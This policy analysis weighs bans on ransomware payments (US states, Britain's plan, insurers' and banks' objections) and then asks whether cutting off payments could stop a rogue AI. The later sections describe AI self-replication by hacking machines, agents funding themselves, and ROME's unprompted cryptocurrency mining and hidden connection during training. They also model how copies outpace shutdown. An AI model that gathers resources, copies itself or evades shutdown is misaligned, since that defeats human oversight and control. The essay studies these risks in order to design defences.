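The dispute over schools is partly about how much harm they would suffer if they could not pay. The lawyer Benjamin Wanger told StateScoop that exempting them was sensible, given the services they provide and the data they hold on children. A Texas school district had paid nearly $550,000 in 2021 to unlock its systems and keep stolen data private. But those services and data also give gangs reason to expect a payment, and Florida's exemption leaves schools as attractive to attackers as before.

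### Have the state bans worked?

Nobody has shown that state bans on ransom payments reduced attacks. In the first half of 2022, ransomware hit ten public bodies in North Carolina: two cities, two counties, two school districts, three colleges and a state agency. None of them paid, according to Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban*. Attacks that year were up on 2021. The count was below the 2020 peak of 17, but it covered only six months, and the same rate over a full year would give 20.

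With so few attacks, a ban's effect would be hard to detect. If a state averages 17 independent attacks a year, chance alone will often produce 13 one year and 21 the next, so if a ban prevented a quarter of attacks, the drop could go unnoticed for years.

A better test would compare many states before and after the bans. Schools would be especially useful to compare, since North Carolina's ban covers them and Florida's doesn't. If bans deter attackers, attacks on North Carolina's schools should have fallen relative to Florida's. No one appears to have published this comparison. Daniel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that attacks on public bodies had not clearly decreased where governments had banned such bodies from paying ransoms, but they gave no figures.

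The evidence on whether public bodies obey a ban is a little better. North Carolina said that none of its ten victims paid in the ban's first year, which suggests that they will comply at least that long, but the state declined to name all the victims. Ron Pierce, who runs an IT consultancy there, predicted that officials would quickly break the law if an attack disabled an emergency call centre.

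Critics expected the bans to fail for reasons beyond attackers' opportunism. Brett Callow, then an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, argued that gangs had an interest in attacking states with bans, because other states would copy the policy if the attacks stopped. This would require unusual solidarity, since each gang would spend its own time attacking victims who cannot pay, while all gangs would share the benefit of discouraging new bans. Callow also argued, more simply and convincingly, that foreign attackers may not be able to tell a public body from a private company.

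Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future, which owns The Record, warned of a second round of extortion. Suppose a school district in North Carolina secretly pays a ransom through a response firm and records the money as the firm's monthly fee. The gang now has proof of an illegal payment and can demand more money to keep quiet. Stricter penalties for paying would make that threat stronger.

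Liska also complained that legislators like bans because they cost nothing, while towns with no full-time security employees need money. North Carolina's ban came with no new security funding, although the state could later receive up to $26.4 million in federal money over four years.

### Bills that did not pass

Other legislatures had more trouble passing bans. In 2022 an Arizona bill died without a committee hearing, and State Senator Diane Savino's proposal in New York did not reach the Senate floor. Savino blamed colleagues who did not understand the subject, and said federal officials offered little guidance beyond telling victims not to pay. Pennsylvania's Senate approved a ban on using public money for ransoms, with an exception if the governor declared a disaster, but the bill then remained in a House committee.

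New York's Senate Bill 6806 would have gone much further than Britain's plan by forbidding any business in the state to pay a ransom. The maximum fine was $10,000, which would have added 2.5% to the cost of a $400,000 ransom, the median payment in Coveware's latest figures. The fine alone would have deterred almost nobody, though companies worried about prosecution or their reputation might still have obeyed.

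The proposed Ransom Disclosure Act would have required public and private organizations to report ransom payments within 48 hours. Congress instead passed CIRCIA, which sets a shorter deadline but covers only critical infrastructure.

Another federal bill, the Ransomware and Financial Stability Act, would have barred financial institutions from making ransom payments above $100,000 without permission from federal law enforcement. In FinCEN's data, the median payment in 2024 was $155,257, so if financial institutions pay similar amounts, more than half of their payments would need permission. But the threshold would be public, and a gang that expected $155,000 could settle for $99,000 to avoid the wait. The limit would then reduce the payment by more than a third without stopping it.

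## Objections from victims, insurers and banks

Many objections to payment bans come from parties with a stake in the outcome. Insurers pay for part of the damage from an attack, and banks could face penalties for processing ransom payments. Their forecasts therefore need independent support. But they have also seen more ransomware cases than most of the officials who write the rules, so their objections deserve answers.

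### Victims with no other way to recover

Some victims may be unable to recover unless they pay. In *Does the proposed UK ransomware payment ban take things too far?*, Westwood and West, who both work for the cyber insurer Resilience, argue that victims usually pay only as a last resort. They also argue that refusing to pay could do more harm than the ransom if people lose health care, water or emergency services.

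This objection assumes that nothing else will restore the systems in time, which attackers work hard to ensure. Writing for another insurer, Coalition, Seymour (2025) cites a figure in *UK Government Issues Response to Public Ransomware Consultation* that 94% of organizations hit by ransomware in the past year said the attackers had targeted their backups.

The objection also assumes that paying works. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright told a parliamentary committee in early 2023 that, in its experience, payment usually produces keys that restore the data and in most cases prevents publication of stolen files, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The Information Commissioner's Office disagrees, holding that paying does not reduce the risk to people whose data was stolen. LockBit kept data it had promised to delete, and few payers in the survey that Veeam cites recovered nearly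 all of their data.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the number of victims without alternatives can fall. The share of victims who recovered from backups rose from 34% to 54% between 2022 and 2024, according to survey figures in The Stack (2024), without a general ban forcing them to prepare. However, some backups will always fail, leaving some victims without that option.

Westwood and West also worry that under a ban, victims would lose the time they gain by negotiating. A payment ban can still allow negotiation, as Florida's does, but a gang that knows its victim cannot pay has little reason to keep talking. Westwood and West expect some attackers to leak or destroy the data sooner.

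### The dilemma of exceptions

One answer to these objections is to let the most desperate victims pay. In the British Home Office's consultation, 43% of respondents wanted exceptions to the ban and 40% did not, a gap of about seven people. Those in favour mainly cited threats to life, national security and critical services. Some wanted high-level approval for each payment, or proof that the victim had exhausted every other option.

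A ban without exceptions may lead to deaths, but exceptions give attackers a reason to target whoever qualifies. *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, 2025) records both concerns from the workshop that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) held on the British proposals. Ministers would have to decide whether to uphold their own law if an attack put lives at risk. Attackers could also point to any exceptions and insist that the victim was able to pay.

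A few exceptions to the ban could make attacks profitable again. In the earlier invented example, an attack costs $20,000 and the ransom is $400,000. Attackers would break even if officials approved payment in one attack out of 20, even if every other victim obeyed the ban. Attackers can also make approval more likely. If officials allow payment when lives are in danger, a gang can destroy a hospital's backups and disable its intensive care systems instead of its payroll.

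A government could keep its criteria secret, but it could not hide an approved payment from the gang that received it.

A ban without exceptions works only if attackers believe the government will hold to it. A gang that expects ministers to give way when patients are dying will assume the ban has an unwritten exception. A respondent to the Home Office suggested, as a compromise, letting the enforcing authority weigh the circumstances before imposing a penalty. Every payment would remain illegal, so attackers could count on being paid less than they could under a written exception, but a hospital's managers would have to pay before knowing whether they would be punished.

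Banks, like hospitals, are candidates for exemption from a payment ban. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, asked for flexibility in extreme cases where an attack could cut off customers or disrupt whole markets. Such requests are reasonable, but each exemption would give attackers another target worth trying.

Seymour expected the British ban to include exceptions. The Cabinet Office mentioned none in December 2026 and described the rule for infrastructure as an "outright ban". If ministers intend to allow no exceptions, they need to offer hospitals enough emergency help to cope with the consequences of not paying. MacColl and his co-authors found that the British state provides very little such help, even to public bodies.

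### Penalties for people who have already been attacked

When the Home Office asked how to deal with organizations that broke the ban, 44% of respondents thought civil penalties were appropriate and 31% thought criminal penalties were. Respondents could choose both. Only 7% thought no measure was appropriate. Others suggested replacing an organization's leaders or publicly naming agencies that failed to comply.

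Critics said that any penalty for paying a ransom would punish the victim a second time. But the penalty would be for the payment, which is a separate decision from anything that let the attackers in, and which puts other people at risk. The objection is fair when the victim had no tolerable choice, for example when a company would have collapsed without paying, so it is partly an argument for exceptions.

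Respondents were more willing to penalize breaches of paperwork rules, which are much easier to follow than a ban on paying ransoms. Fifty-two percent supported civil penalties for breaching the advance notice regime, and 58% supported them for failing to report an attack.

The Home Office also asked organizations who should be legally responsible under the advance notice regime. In response, 64% chose the organization itself, 11% a named individual and 20% both. One organization argued that personal liability would make someone act, since otherwise the problem "isn't really" anyone's. Another said that named individuals act under duress and may lack the authority to comply. The choice is hardest for public hospitals, because fining the hospital takes money from patient care and fining the manager may punish someone who paid to protect patients.

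Governments could instead reward companies that refuse to pay. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, summarizes research suggesting "safe havens" for these companies. Paying quickly can reduce a company's liability for stolen data, so a company that refuses takes a legal risk while other potential victims get much of the benefit. A safe haven would presumably limit that risk.

### Payments that go underground

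Several respondents warned the Home Office that penalties would discourage victims from reporting attacks. This assumes that victims would otherwise report them, and the evidence on that conflicts. Response firms at the RUSI workshop said that in "almost all" of their cases the client agreed to tell the police, but MacColl and colleagues caution that firms willing to attend the workshop may be unusually keen on reporting. The US Senate staff figure suggests that victims tell the government about only a quarter of attacks.

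Lawyers and response firms at the workshop expected some large, privately owned infrastructure companies to try to evade a ban by paying through subsidiaries or offices abroad.

A reporting duty makes secret payments harder. A large company that paid in breach of the British ban would also have to hide the attack or leave the payment out of its report, and its staff, lawyers and response firm would have to keep quiet. The duty does less to stop a foreign parent company from paying. MacColl and colleagues think the ban may ultimately depend on other countries adopting bans of their own.

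### Attacks on everyone else, and on the smallest

Many opponents of a targeted ban predict that attackers will move to victims it does not cover. Many also say that attackers are opportunists who attack regardless of whom a ban covers. These claims cannot both be true of the same gang, but gangs differ, so a ban could divert some and have no effect on others.

Zorz leaves open whether the British ban will push attackers towards private companies, and nobody appears to have measured such a shift after any ransom ban.

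The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* included a complete ban on ransom payments among its options. Such a ban would cover every victim in the country, but it would also remove payment as a last resort for the organizations least able to manage without it.

AFME says its members' threat intelligence shows that criminals already target small businesses because their defences are weaker. It fears some could go bankrupt if they could not pay a ransom. Participants at the RUSI workshop shared this concern about schools, local councils and small firms, and some thought better support had to come before any ban.

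Even a targeted ban could reach many small firms. AFME assumed that it would cover every regulated financial company, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority regulates about 41,500, from global banks to small local businesses. AFME found this hard to reconcile with the Home Office's estimate that the ban would cover only 1% of the private sector. The government's unpublished list of critical companies will determine which firms are covered, but small firms on the list also need to know that they are on it and what the ban requires.

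The government has responded with £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses, about 0.6% of the almost £15 billion that it estimates cyber attacks cost British organizations each year. Much of the help will go to firms that are still allowed to pay ransoms. The Cabinet Office announced no comparable fund for schools and councils, which are banned from paying them.

This objection is well supported for public bodies. Most state and local government victims in Sophos's survey paid, which suggests that many are not ready to refuse. The objection is a stronger argument for funding their defences before a ban starts than for never having a ban.

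### Reviews that take longer than the deadline

Home Office officials told the RUSI workshop that a new round-the-clock unit would review payments under the advance notice regime and aim to give victims an initial response within 72 hours. The estimated cost was £17.3 million a year.

Westwood and West point out that many attackers also set a 72-hour deadline before they leak the data or raise the price, so a review that took the full 72 hours would use up the whole deadline. Some workshop participants doubted that the unit could meet its target in busy periods. Others disliked officials "playing God" with a company's survival, and AFME expected some decisions to end in litigation.

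But a review is partly meant to cause delay. MacColl and colleagues cite earlier research finding that victims who take their time are less likely to pay. Response firms at the workshop added that some clients become less interested in paying once they know a government agency will hear about it.

That second effect does not require a review. MacColl and colleagues suggested that victims could report a payment after making it and include the ransom note and the attackers' wallet details. The British plan of December 2026 is similar, as Martin describes it.

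Others would hand the review to the private sector. Wired-Gov's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals* (2026) carries a proposal to encourage victims to work with accredited response firms, which would check for sanctions and judge whether payment was necessary. Westwood and West propose a compulsory checklist. Before paying, a victim would have to confirm that:

- the recipient is not under sanctions
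- no usable backups exist
- someone has assessed the harm a leak would do
- payment is the last workable option.

They would leave these checks to the insurance industry's existing process, while uninsured victims might still need government approval. That would be faster, but it would give companies a new reason to buy insurance from firms like Resilience. Response firms also have a conflict of interest if they charge for processing the payment.

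Speed is still a problem without the British review unit, because any exception to the ban would require someone to decide before the attackers' deadline whether a victim qualified.

### What insurers pay for

Cyber insurance can cover much more than a ransom. Seymour says policies help fund guidance during and after an attack, negotiation with the attackers and sanctions checks. Some also cover income lost while systems are down, the cost of restoring them, or the ransom itself. The Stack reported in 2023 that insurers were narrowing their policies. Some had lowered limits for particular losses, excluded old systems or required clients to bear a share of the cost.

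Critics think insurance cover for ransoms makes it too easy to pay, because the victim spends someone else's money. The cover may also help a gang set its price, since a gang that finds a policy with a $1 million ransom limit has little reason to ask for less. The insurer Coalition advises clients to guard their policies so that intruders cannot use them as a "negotiation playbook".

But an insurer that covers lost income as well as the ransom has to compare the cost of paying with the cost of refusing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a client's refusal to pay would cost $900,000 in lost income and repairs, and that paying a $400,000 ransom would reduce those costs to $300,000. Paying would cost the insurer $700,000 in total, which is $200,000 less than refusing. If better backups had kept the cost of refusing to $500,000, refusing would be $200,000 cheaper.

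Independent research is similarly mixed. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl, 2023) drew on interviews with 65 professionals and a British government survey of security breaches. The interviewees disagreed about whether insured victims were more likely to pay. In the researchers' model, the effect of insurance depended on how badly the attack interrupted business, how hard it was to restore the systems and whether the attackers had taken sensitive data, which could explain the disagreement.

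*Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, a RUSI study by MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, found that insurance was not fuelling ransomware by encouraging payment, but was "not instilling ransom discipline" either (quoted in SC Magazine's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom*, 2023). Insurers did seem to be raising minimum security standards, particularly among small and medium-sized businesses.

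The same team wrote both studies, so neither independently confirms the other. Interviews also record what professionals believe, so a better test would compare the payment rates of insured and uninsured victims with similar backups and damage.

Survey figures in The Stack (2024) count against the simplest version of the charge, that more insurance brings more claims. The share of organizations with cyber insurance rose from 51% to 66% in two years, while the number claiming on their policies fell by a third. The figures do not show what insured victims would have done without insurance.

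British insurers have since tried to impose some of the missing discipline. In May 2024, three associations of insurers and brokers published guidance for victims considering a payment. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Insurance and NCSC Join Forces to Fight Ransomware Payments* (2024) reports that the guidance grew out of the RUSI study, which the National Cyber Security Centre had sponsored.

### What insurers told governments

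Insurers have lobbied against bans for years. In January 2023 the Association of British Insurers and the International Underwriting Association told Parliament that a ban would increase insolvencies and unemployment, and that if the government imposed one, it should be ready to provide relief for victims. In the same year the Insurance Council of Australia urged its government to be cautious, according to iTnews' *Australian insurers warn against outright ransomware payment ban*. The insurer Coalition told the Home Office that a ban might limit victims' options and do more harm to the public.

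The law firm BCLP reports that insurers also worry that organizations covered by the ban would face higher premiums, that some would become uninsurable, and that clients and insurers would argue over which organizations the ban covered. Insurance Business' *Proposed ransom ban raises underwriting pressure on cyber insurers* adds that the British proposals could affect kidnap and ransom policies, an established line of business in London.

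These objections are self-interested, but insurers have interests on both sides. A ban would spare them the cost of ransoms while leaving them to pay for longer shutdowns. Their opposition suggests that they expect the longer shutdowns to cost more than the ransoms, or that they fear losing clients who want ransom cover.

The warning about insolvencies holds only if the victim can afford the ransom and paying it will solve the problem. It also applies mainly to a ban on payments by private companies. Hospitals and councils do not go out of business as companies do, so the warning has less force against the targeted ban Britain has chosen.

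### Who is liable when a bank carries the money

In April 2025 AFME asked the Home Office who would be liable for a forbidden payment: the victim, the intermediary that arranged it, the bank that processed it, or several people within any of them. AFME said that intermediaries often encourage victims not to tell their banks about an attack, so a bank may process a ransom payment without knowing it.

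AFME argued that if banks were liable, they would have to check every payment more strictly and would stop some legitimate ones by mistake. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges in a month, and ten of them are ransoms. A filter that caught nine of the ten but wrongly stopped 1% of the others would hold up about 1,000 legitimate payments, or about 111 for every ransom it caught.

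AFME's members would pay for these checks, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. But Brammer's independent study of the payment chain also found that banks may not recognize a ransom payment unless the customer tells them.

One solution is to hold a bank liable only if it knew about the ransom or ignored clear signs of one. That would protect innocent customers, but it would give banks a reason not to ask questions. Strict liability, which OFAC says applies to sanctions violations, would make banks more careful and probably lead some to refuse large cryptocurrency purchases. AFME asked whether the Home Office would instead supply tags or markers to help banks identify ransom payments.

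The Home Office said in July 2025 that it was discussing liability with the finance sector. The Cabinet Office's announcement in December 2026 did not mention banks.

### One hospital under three rules

Suppose intruders encrypt a hospital's patient records and laboratory systems. They sabotaged the backups weeks earlier, so no clean copy remains. They demand $400,000 within 72 hours. The hospital's staff think they could rebuild everything in 28 days, or in eight with a decryption key. These numbers are invented.

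Under a strict ban, the hospital sends ambulances elsewhere and works on paper during the 28 days it takes to rebuild its systems. Its bank and response firm will not help it pay. If managers believe patients will die, they may look for someone abroad to pay the ransom on the hospital's behalf, and prosecutors must then decide whether to charge the managers.

Under a ban with exceptions, the hospital applies at once for permission to pay. It has to show that lives are in danger and that its backups are useless. The hospital recovers on day 11 if officials approve the payment just before the deadline, but it is still down for 28 days if they refuse.

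Under a reporting rule, the board can pay the $400,000 ransom on the first day, and the hospital can recover by day eight and file its report on time. But the payment gives the gang a reason to attack another hospital.

For this one hospital, reporting is the best rule. The comparison changes if a ban prevents other attacks. Suppose hospitals suffer 100 attacks a year. In 75 of them, the hospital restores its systems from backups in five days under any rule. The other 25 hospitals are like this one and would pay if they could. Under a ban with exceptions, officials let five of them pay.

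| Rule | Disruption at a hospital with failed backups | Total disruption from 100 attacks | Fall in attacks needed to match reporting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | 8 days | 575 days | None |
| Ban with exceptions | 11 days if approved, 28 if not | 990 days | 42% |
| Strict ban | 28 days | 1,075 days | 47% |

A strict ban would thus have to prevent almost half of all attacks for hospitals as a group to lose less time than under reporting. No ban has been shown to do that. If a decryption key saved only ten days instead of 20, a ban would have to prevent 23% of attacks. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on how well the keys work, and much of the evidence on that comes from companies that advise victims or sell them backups.

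Days of disruption are also a crude measure. Officials would presumably grant exceptions to the hospitals where patients were in most danger, so five approvals could save many lives while reducing total disruption by only 8%. But five payments in 100 attacks, or one in 20, would be enough for the attackers in the earlier example to recover their costs.

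## How much a rogue AI would depend on payments

A ransom ban is meant to remove a gang's reason to attack, whereas cutting off payments to a rogue AI would be meant to deny it what it needs to keep running. The argument is that a rogue AI needs computing power, which costs money, and that this money passes through a small number of intermediaries, which the law can make refuse it.

Denton makes the fullest case for the last two steps in a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. The post gives his own views, not necessarily the Bank's. Many proposals for controlling AI focus on the chips needed to train models. Denton argues that a trained model can later become much more capable if it gains access to tools, and that money is one of the most useful tools. Banks and card networks can also restore access they have cut off, so a government could relax the rules if fears about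 AI agents proved exaggerated.

He concludes that withdrawing financial access could act as a kill switch, because an AI system without it cannot operate at a meaningful scale in today's economy. He supports this by analogy with sanctions and money laundering rules, not with evidence about AI systems. The claim is also limited to operating at scale, and a rogue AI that stayed small might still do serious harm.

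### What it costs to keep running

The first step is the hardest to dispute, since an AI that is not running cannot do anything. But it may not need much hardware to run. One of the models tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) ran on a single data-centre chip.

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, raised the question of revenue in 2024. It described a threat called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on METR's work to list what such an agent would have to do: earn money for its operations, obtain new computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt to security measures.

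In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that an agent can support itself if *R* ≥ *C*, where *R* is its expected revenue over a day or a week and *C* is its costs in the same period. These costs include running the model, renting servers, paying for outside software, transaction fees and failed attempts.

They found little evidence that agents can meet this condition for long. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous work. An agent with that income and cost would have about $32 left for everything else. The two figures describe different systems, and both come from people with something to promote, but they suggest that simple online work might barely cover the cost of running an agent.

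Skilled work pays more, but in a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, leading agents completed only about 2.5% to a professional standard. Agents have improved quickly since then, so that score is a poor guide to what they could earn now. Competition may be a more lasting obstacle. A rogue AI selling code would compete with companies that have bank accounts, reputations and models at least as good. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't have to compete everywhere, because it could survive on one profitable niche or work only when prices are favourable.

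A rogue AI might earn even more from crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue could drift into illegal work even if its developer never intended that. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run, a ransom of $400,000, the median in Coveware's latest figures, would pay for one copy for about 45 years, or 100 copies for more than five months. A ban that stopped 90% of ransom payments might make attacks unprofitable for a gang, but a rogue AI needs only enough money to keep running, and the remaining 10% could easily cover that.

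### Computing power that nobody sells

A rogue AI could avoid paying for computing power by running on machines that someone else pays for. In Air and colleagues' tests, AI models broke into other machines and set up working copies of a model there. The most successful model that anyone can download did this in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it installed a copy of a different model because it had no access to its own files. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%.

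The researchers told the models to do this. They also gave each target one simple flaw and no other defences, so success rates would be lower against well-protected machines. But agents have also broken into real systems, as OpenAI's did at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic group, were more sceptical. Their survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), which the University of Bern (2026) announced in June, describes copying onto outside machines as still out of reach. It relies on earlier tests in which models struggled to complete the whole process, particularly the identity checks. Air and colleagues' results have made that judgement outdated. An AI that breaks into a server avoids the identity checks it would face when renting one.

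An AI can also turn computing power into money. ROME is an open-source model for agents, built by a team that Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* describes as affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report on the model, describes a burst of security violations that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged from the team's servers during training. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several training runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the model was running code.

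ROME diverted some of the team's chips to mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside address. Neither was part of any task it had been given, and the team calls them side effects of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A ban on paying AI agents would not have prevented the mining, because a miner earns coins without a customer. The ban could have mattered only if someone had later tried to exchange the coins for ordinary money.

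ROME is good evidence that a model can seek resources without being told to, but much weaker evidence that a model could finance an escape. ROME was still on its developers' servers, and the report does not give the amount it mined or identify who would have received the coins.

People could supply computing power as well. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agent's copies share their income with its developer, who then has a reason to keep them running. Other developers might release an agent as an experiment and ask for nothing. If a helper rents a server with an ordinary bank card, the payment looks like any other customer's. A payment rule has more effect on helpers who work for wages, since the agent must pay them.

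### Cryptocurrency leaves some intermediaries in place

The third step is that money passes through a few intermediaries. Denton accepts that agents could use cryptocurrency to avoid banks, but he thinks most meaningful economic activity still depends on the regulated financial system. An agent would usually have to convert its cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and an exchange could refuse to do this. He also expects even decentralized networks to become concentrated around a few large exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

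*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) is less confident. A bank can freeze an account, but no single company or government can normally freeze a Bitcoin address or stop a payment from it, and an agent can create as many addresses as it likes. Marino and Juels agree that exchanges are a point of control, but note that some check their customers poorly. They argue that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, because acquiring it is almost the same as acquiring resources. For a similar reason, METR has tested whether models can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

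Allen and colleagues report that the new systems for payments by agents rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, and that the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. Ari Juels worked on both papers, which disagree less than they seem to. A rogue AI would be hard to cut off if it held Bitcoin, but if it held dollar stablecoins, the issuer could make its money worthless by freezing it.

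Bitcoin is enough for some purchases. Qu and colleagues point to a growing number of companies that sell AI models and cloud computing for cryptocurrency, so an agent might never need an exchange. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software designed to buy servers with Bitcoin and copy itself onto them after a person sets up the first one. The researchers ran it on a replica of the Bitcoin network and of the market for rented servers, so no real company could become suspicious and close an account.

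The fourth step, making intermediaries refuse, depends partly on who has a legal duty to refuse. Allen and colleagues explain that US rules since 2013 have treated cryptocurrency exchanges, but not ordinary users, as money transmitters. If one agent pays another directly, there may be no regulated business between them. But when an agent buys computing power, there is always a seller, and a cloud company has premises, bank accounts and managers that a court can reach, at least in countries that cooperate.

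The seller can also shut down the server, which is a stronger option than refusing payment. Allen and colleagues criticize the common claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because whoever runs the server can still switch the agent off. Qu and colleagues also note that shutting down the server can stop an agent that exists in only one place, however much money it has. Refusing payment works more slowly, because an agent that has already paid for a month can run until the month ends.

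The clearest example of an AI getting rich depended on people. They gave Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, a wallet containing a novelty token called GOAT and told it about the token. The chatbot promoted GOAT, and its holding rose above $1 million, according to Marino and Juels. It would still have had to find buyers for its holding before it could spend $1 million on servers.

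| Case | Setting | What it gained | Where a payment rule could have applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog-writing agent | Live websites, set up by a developer | About $200 in a week | The platform that paid for the posts |
| Truth Terminal | Live markets, with a wallet that people supplied | Tokens worth over $1 million | An exchange, when it sold the tokens |
| ROME | Its developers' training servers | Chips diverted to mining | An exchange, if anyone sold the coins |
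| Models tested by Air and colleagues | Deliberately vulnerable machines | Machines for new copies | Nowhere |
| Self-copying server software | Replica of a real market | Rented servers | The company renting them out |

### Gangs want money, but a rogue AI only needs it

A ransomware gang has a reason to do something else if its attacks stop making money, but a rogue AI with a goal other than money does not. If a ban prevents it from buying computing power, it still needs some and has more reason to steal it or find a helper.

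A rogue AI's goal may not matter much. Allen and colleagues cite the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. An agent whose developer told it to make money would be more like a ransomware gang, since a payment ban would frustrate its goal as well as its means. But even that agent might keep trying for as long as it could run, whereas a criminal compares ransomware with other ways to earn a living.

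A rogue AI is more vulnerable than a gang in that it stops running as soon as it loses its last machine. It can start again only if a stored copy survives and a person or another agent runs it. Cl0p, by contrast, could survive a failed campaign on its savings, and its members kept functioning when victims stopped paying.

The difference also changes which payments matter. Ransom rules block a gang's income. In an invented example, a rogue AI earns $300 a week and costs $168 a week to run. Intermediaries would have to block more than 44% of its income before it could no longer cover its costs, and savings could keep it running after that. Blocking its spending could stop it much sooner, because it couldn't use its savings either. But while each customer who refuses to pay reduces the AI's income a little, a block on spending fails if even one seller with enough computing power accepts its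 money.

### How much a cut-off would slow it

Qu and colleagues expect central control by governments and cloud companies to make self-supporting agents rarer but not eliminate them. In their account, an agent that copies itself persists if new copies appear faster than people shut old ones down. Payment rules can slow the copying, and if the two rates are close, a modest delay could determine whether the agent persists.

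Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people shut down five of every 100 copies of a rogue AI each day. For every 100 copies, the AI adds ten a day on servers it rents and either three or six a day on machines it breaks into.

| Purchases blocked | Three new copies a day from theft | Six new copies a day from theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles in 9 days | Doubles in 7 days |
| Half | Doubles in 23 days | Doubles in 12 days |
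| All | Halves in 34 days | Doubles in 70 days |

If theft is rare, cutting off all payments makes the number of copies shrink instead of grow. If theft alone replaces copies faster than people can remove them, even a perfect payment ban only slows the growth. Investigators could still use the extra weeks to find the copies and warn the owners of the machines.

Blocking purchases would probably lead to more theft, at least by an AI capable of both, but the example assumes it wouldn't. The rapid improvement in Air and colleagues' tests suggests that theft will become easier unless defences also improve. Better security would make the payment rule more effective. With half of purchases blocked, fixing enough flaws to cut theft from six copies a day to three would lengthen the doubling time from 12 days to 23.

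## Which agents and payments a ban would cover

A business can block a rogue AI's purchases only if it can recognize them, so a ban would need a definition that a shop, bank or cloud company could apply using what it knows when the payment arrives. The obvious definitions would cover many ordinary payments and miss some of the dangerous ones.

### Building a definition

A legislature would first have to define "AI agent". Software has long paid bills automatically, and a ban should not cover a standing order for the rent. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a note from the law firm Fenwick by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, distinguishes such tools from systems that make their own decisions to pursue a user's goal.

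*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for AP2, an open standard whose development Google led, uses a more technical test. A participant counts as agentic if a large language model handles its communications or does any of its processing. But an agent could write a simple script, with no language model in it, that pays for a server every month. A safer test would be whether an AI system decided on the payment, whatever software sent it.

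A ban on agents that pay with no human involved would cover some ordinary purchases. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent may buy them while she is asleep, but she chose the shoes, set the limit and will get the bill. The same ban would miss a fraudster who personally approves every payment his agent makes under a false name.

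A ban on agents with no verified owner comes closer, because it requires someone to be responsible for the agent. But whether an agent has a verified owner depends on who is checking. A shop may not know whose agent is buying, while the bank that issued the card knows the cardholder's name and address. A rogue AI using a stolen identity would pass the check. "Owner" is also ambiguous. One company may own the model, another the agent's software and a third the wallet, and it may be that none of them has agreed to be responsible for what the agent buys.

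Registration would be the easiest test to apply, because a business could look the agent up. Denton's proposal to register agents' wallets would make this possible. But a student who wrote a shopping agent and gave it her own card would break the law until she registered it. A registered agent can also escape its owner's control, or a thief can steal the key that proves its identity. Registration helps show who is responsible for an agent, but an unregistered agent may still have an owner who answers for it.

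A more workable ban would cover a payment if:

1. an AI system decided to make it or arranged to receive it, and
2. neither the other party nor any intermediary could, by reasonable checks, trace that system to a person or firm that answers for it.

To answer for an agent, a person or firm would have to accept legal responsibility for its payments. A business would break the ban only if it skipped the checks or ignored what they showed, so a shop deceived by a stolen identity would not be liable.

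Under this definition, a buyer can stay anonymous to a shop as long as the bank knows who the buyer is. But the definition leaves out a rogue AI whose developer is known and accepts responsibility but cannot stop it. To cut off that AI's money, a government would have to name the AI's wallets, as governments do under sanctions law.

### What each payment system reveals

Whether anyone can trace an agent depends largely on how it pays, and card payments are the easiest to trace. Under Visa's protocol, an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its request, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a valid signature shows that the request comes from a trustworthy source and that nobody has altered it. Visa designed the system to help merchants distinguish agents it has approved from malicious bots.

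That signature identifies the agent but not the shopper. When Visa introduced the protocol, it explained that separate data can indicate whether the shopper has an account with the merchant or has dealt with it before. According to Visa's published code, *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the agent can also pass on the shopper's email address, phone number or loyalty number if the shopper consents. Even if the merchant receives none of this data, the card issuer knows who its customer is.

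AP2 concentrates on proving that someone authorized the purchase. If the shopper will be absent when the agent buys, the process works like this:

1. The shopper approves a set of limits, such as the item and the highest price, on a screen that no language model controls.
2. Her approval creates a signed "mandate" containing the agent's public key, so that only that agent can use it.
3. The agent finds a suitable offer, and the merchant signs the details of the sale.
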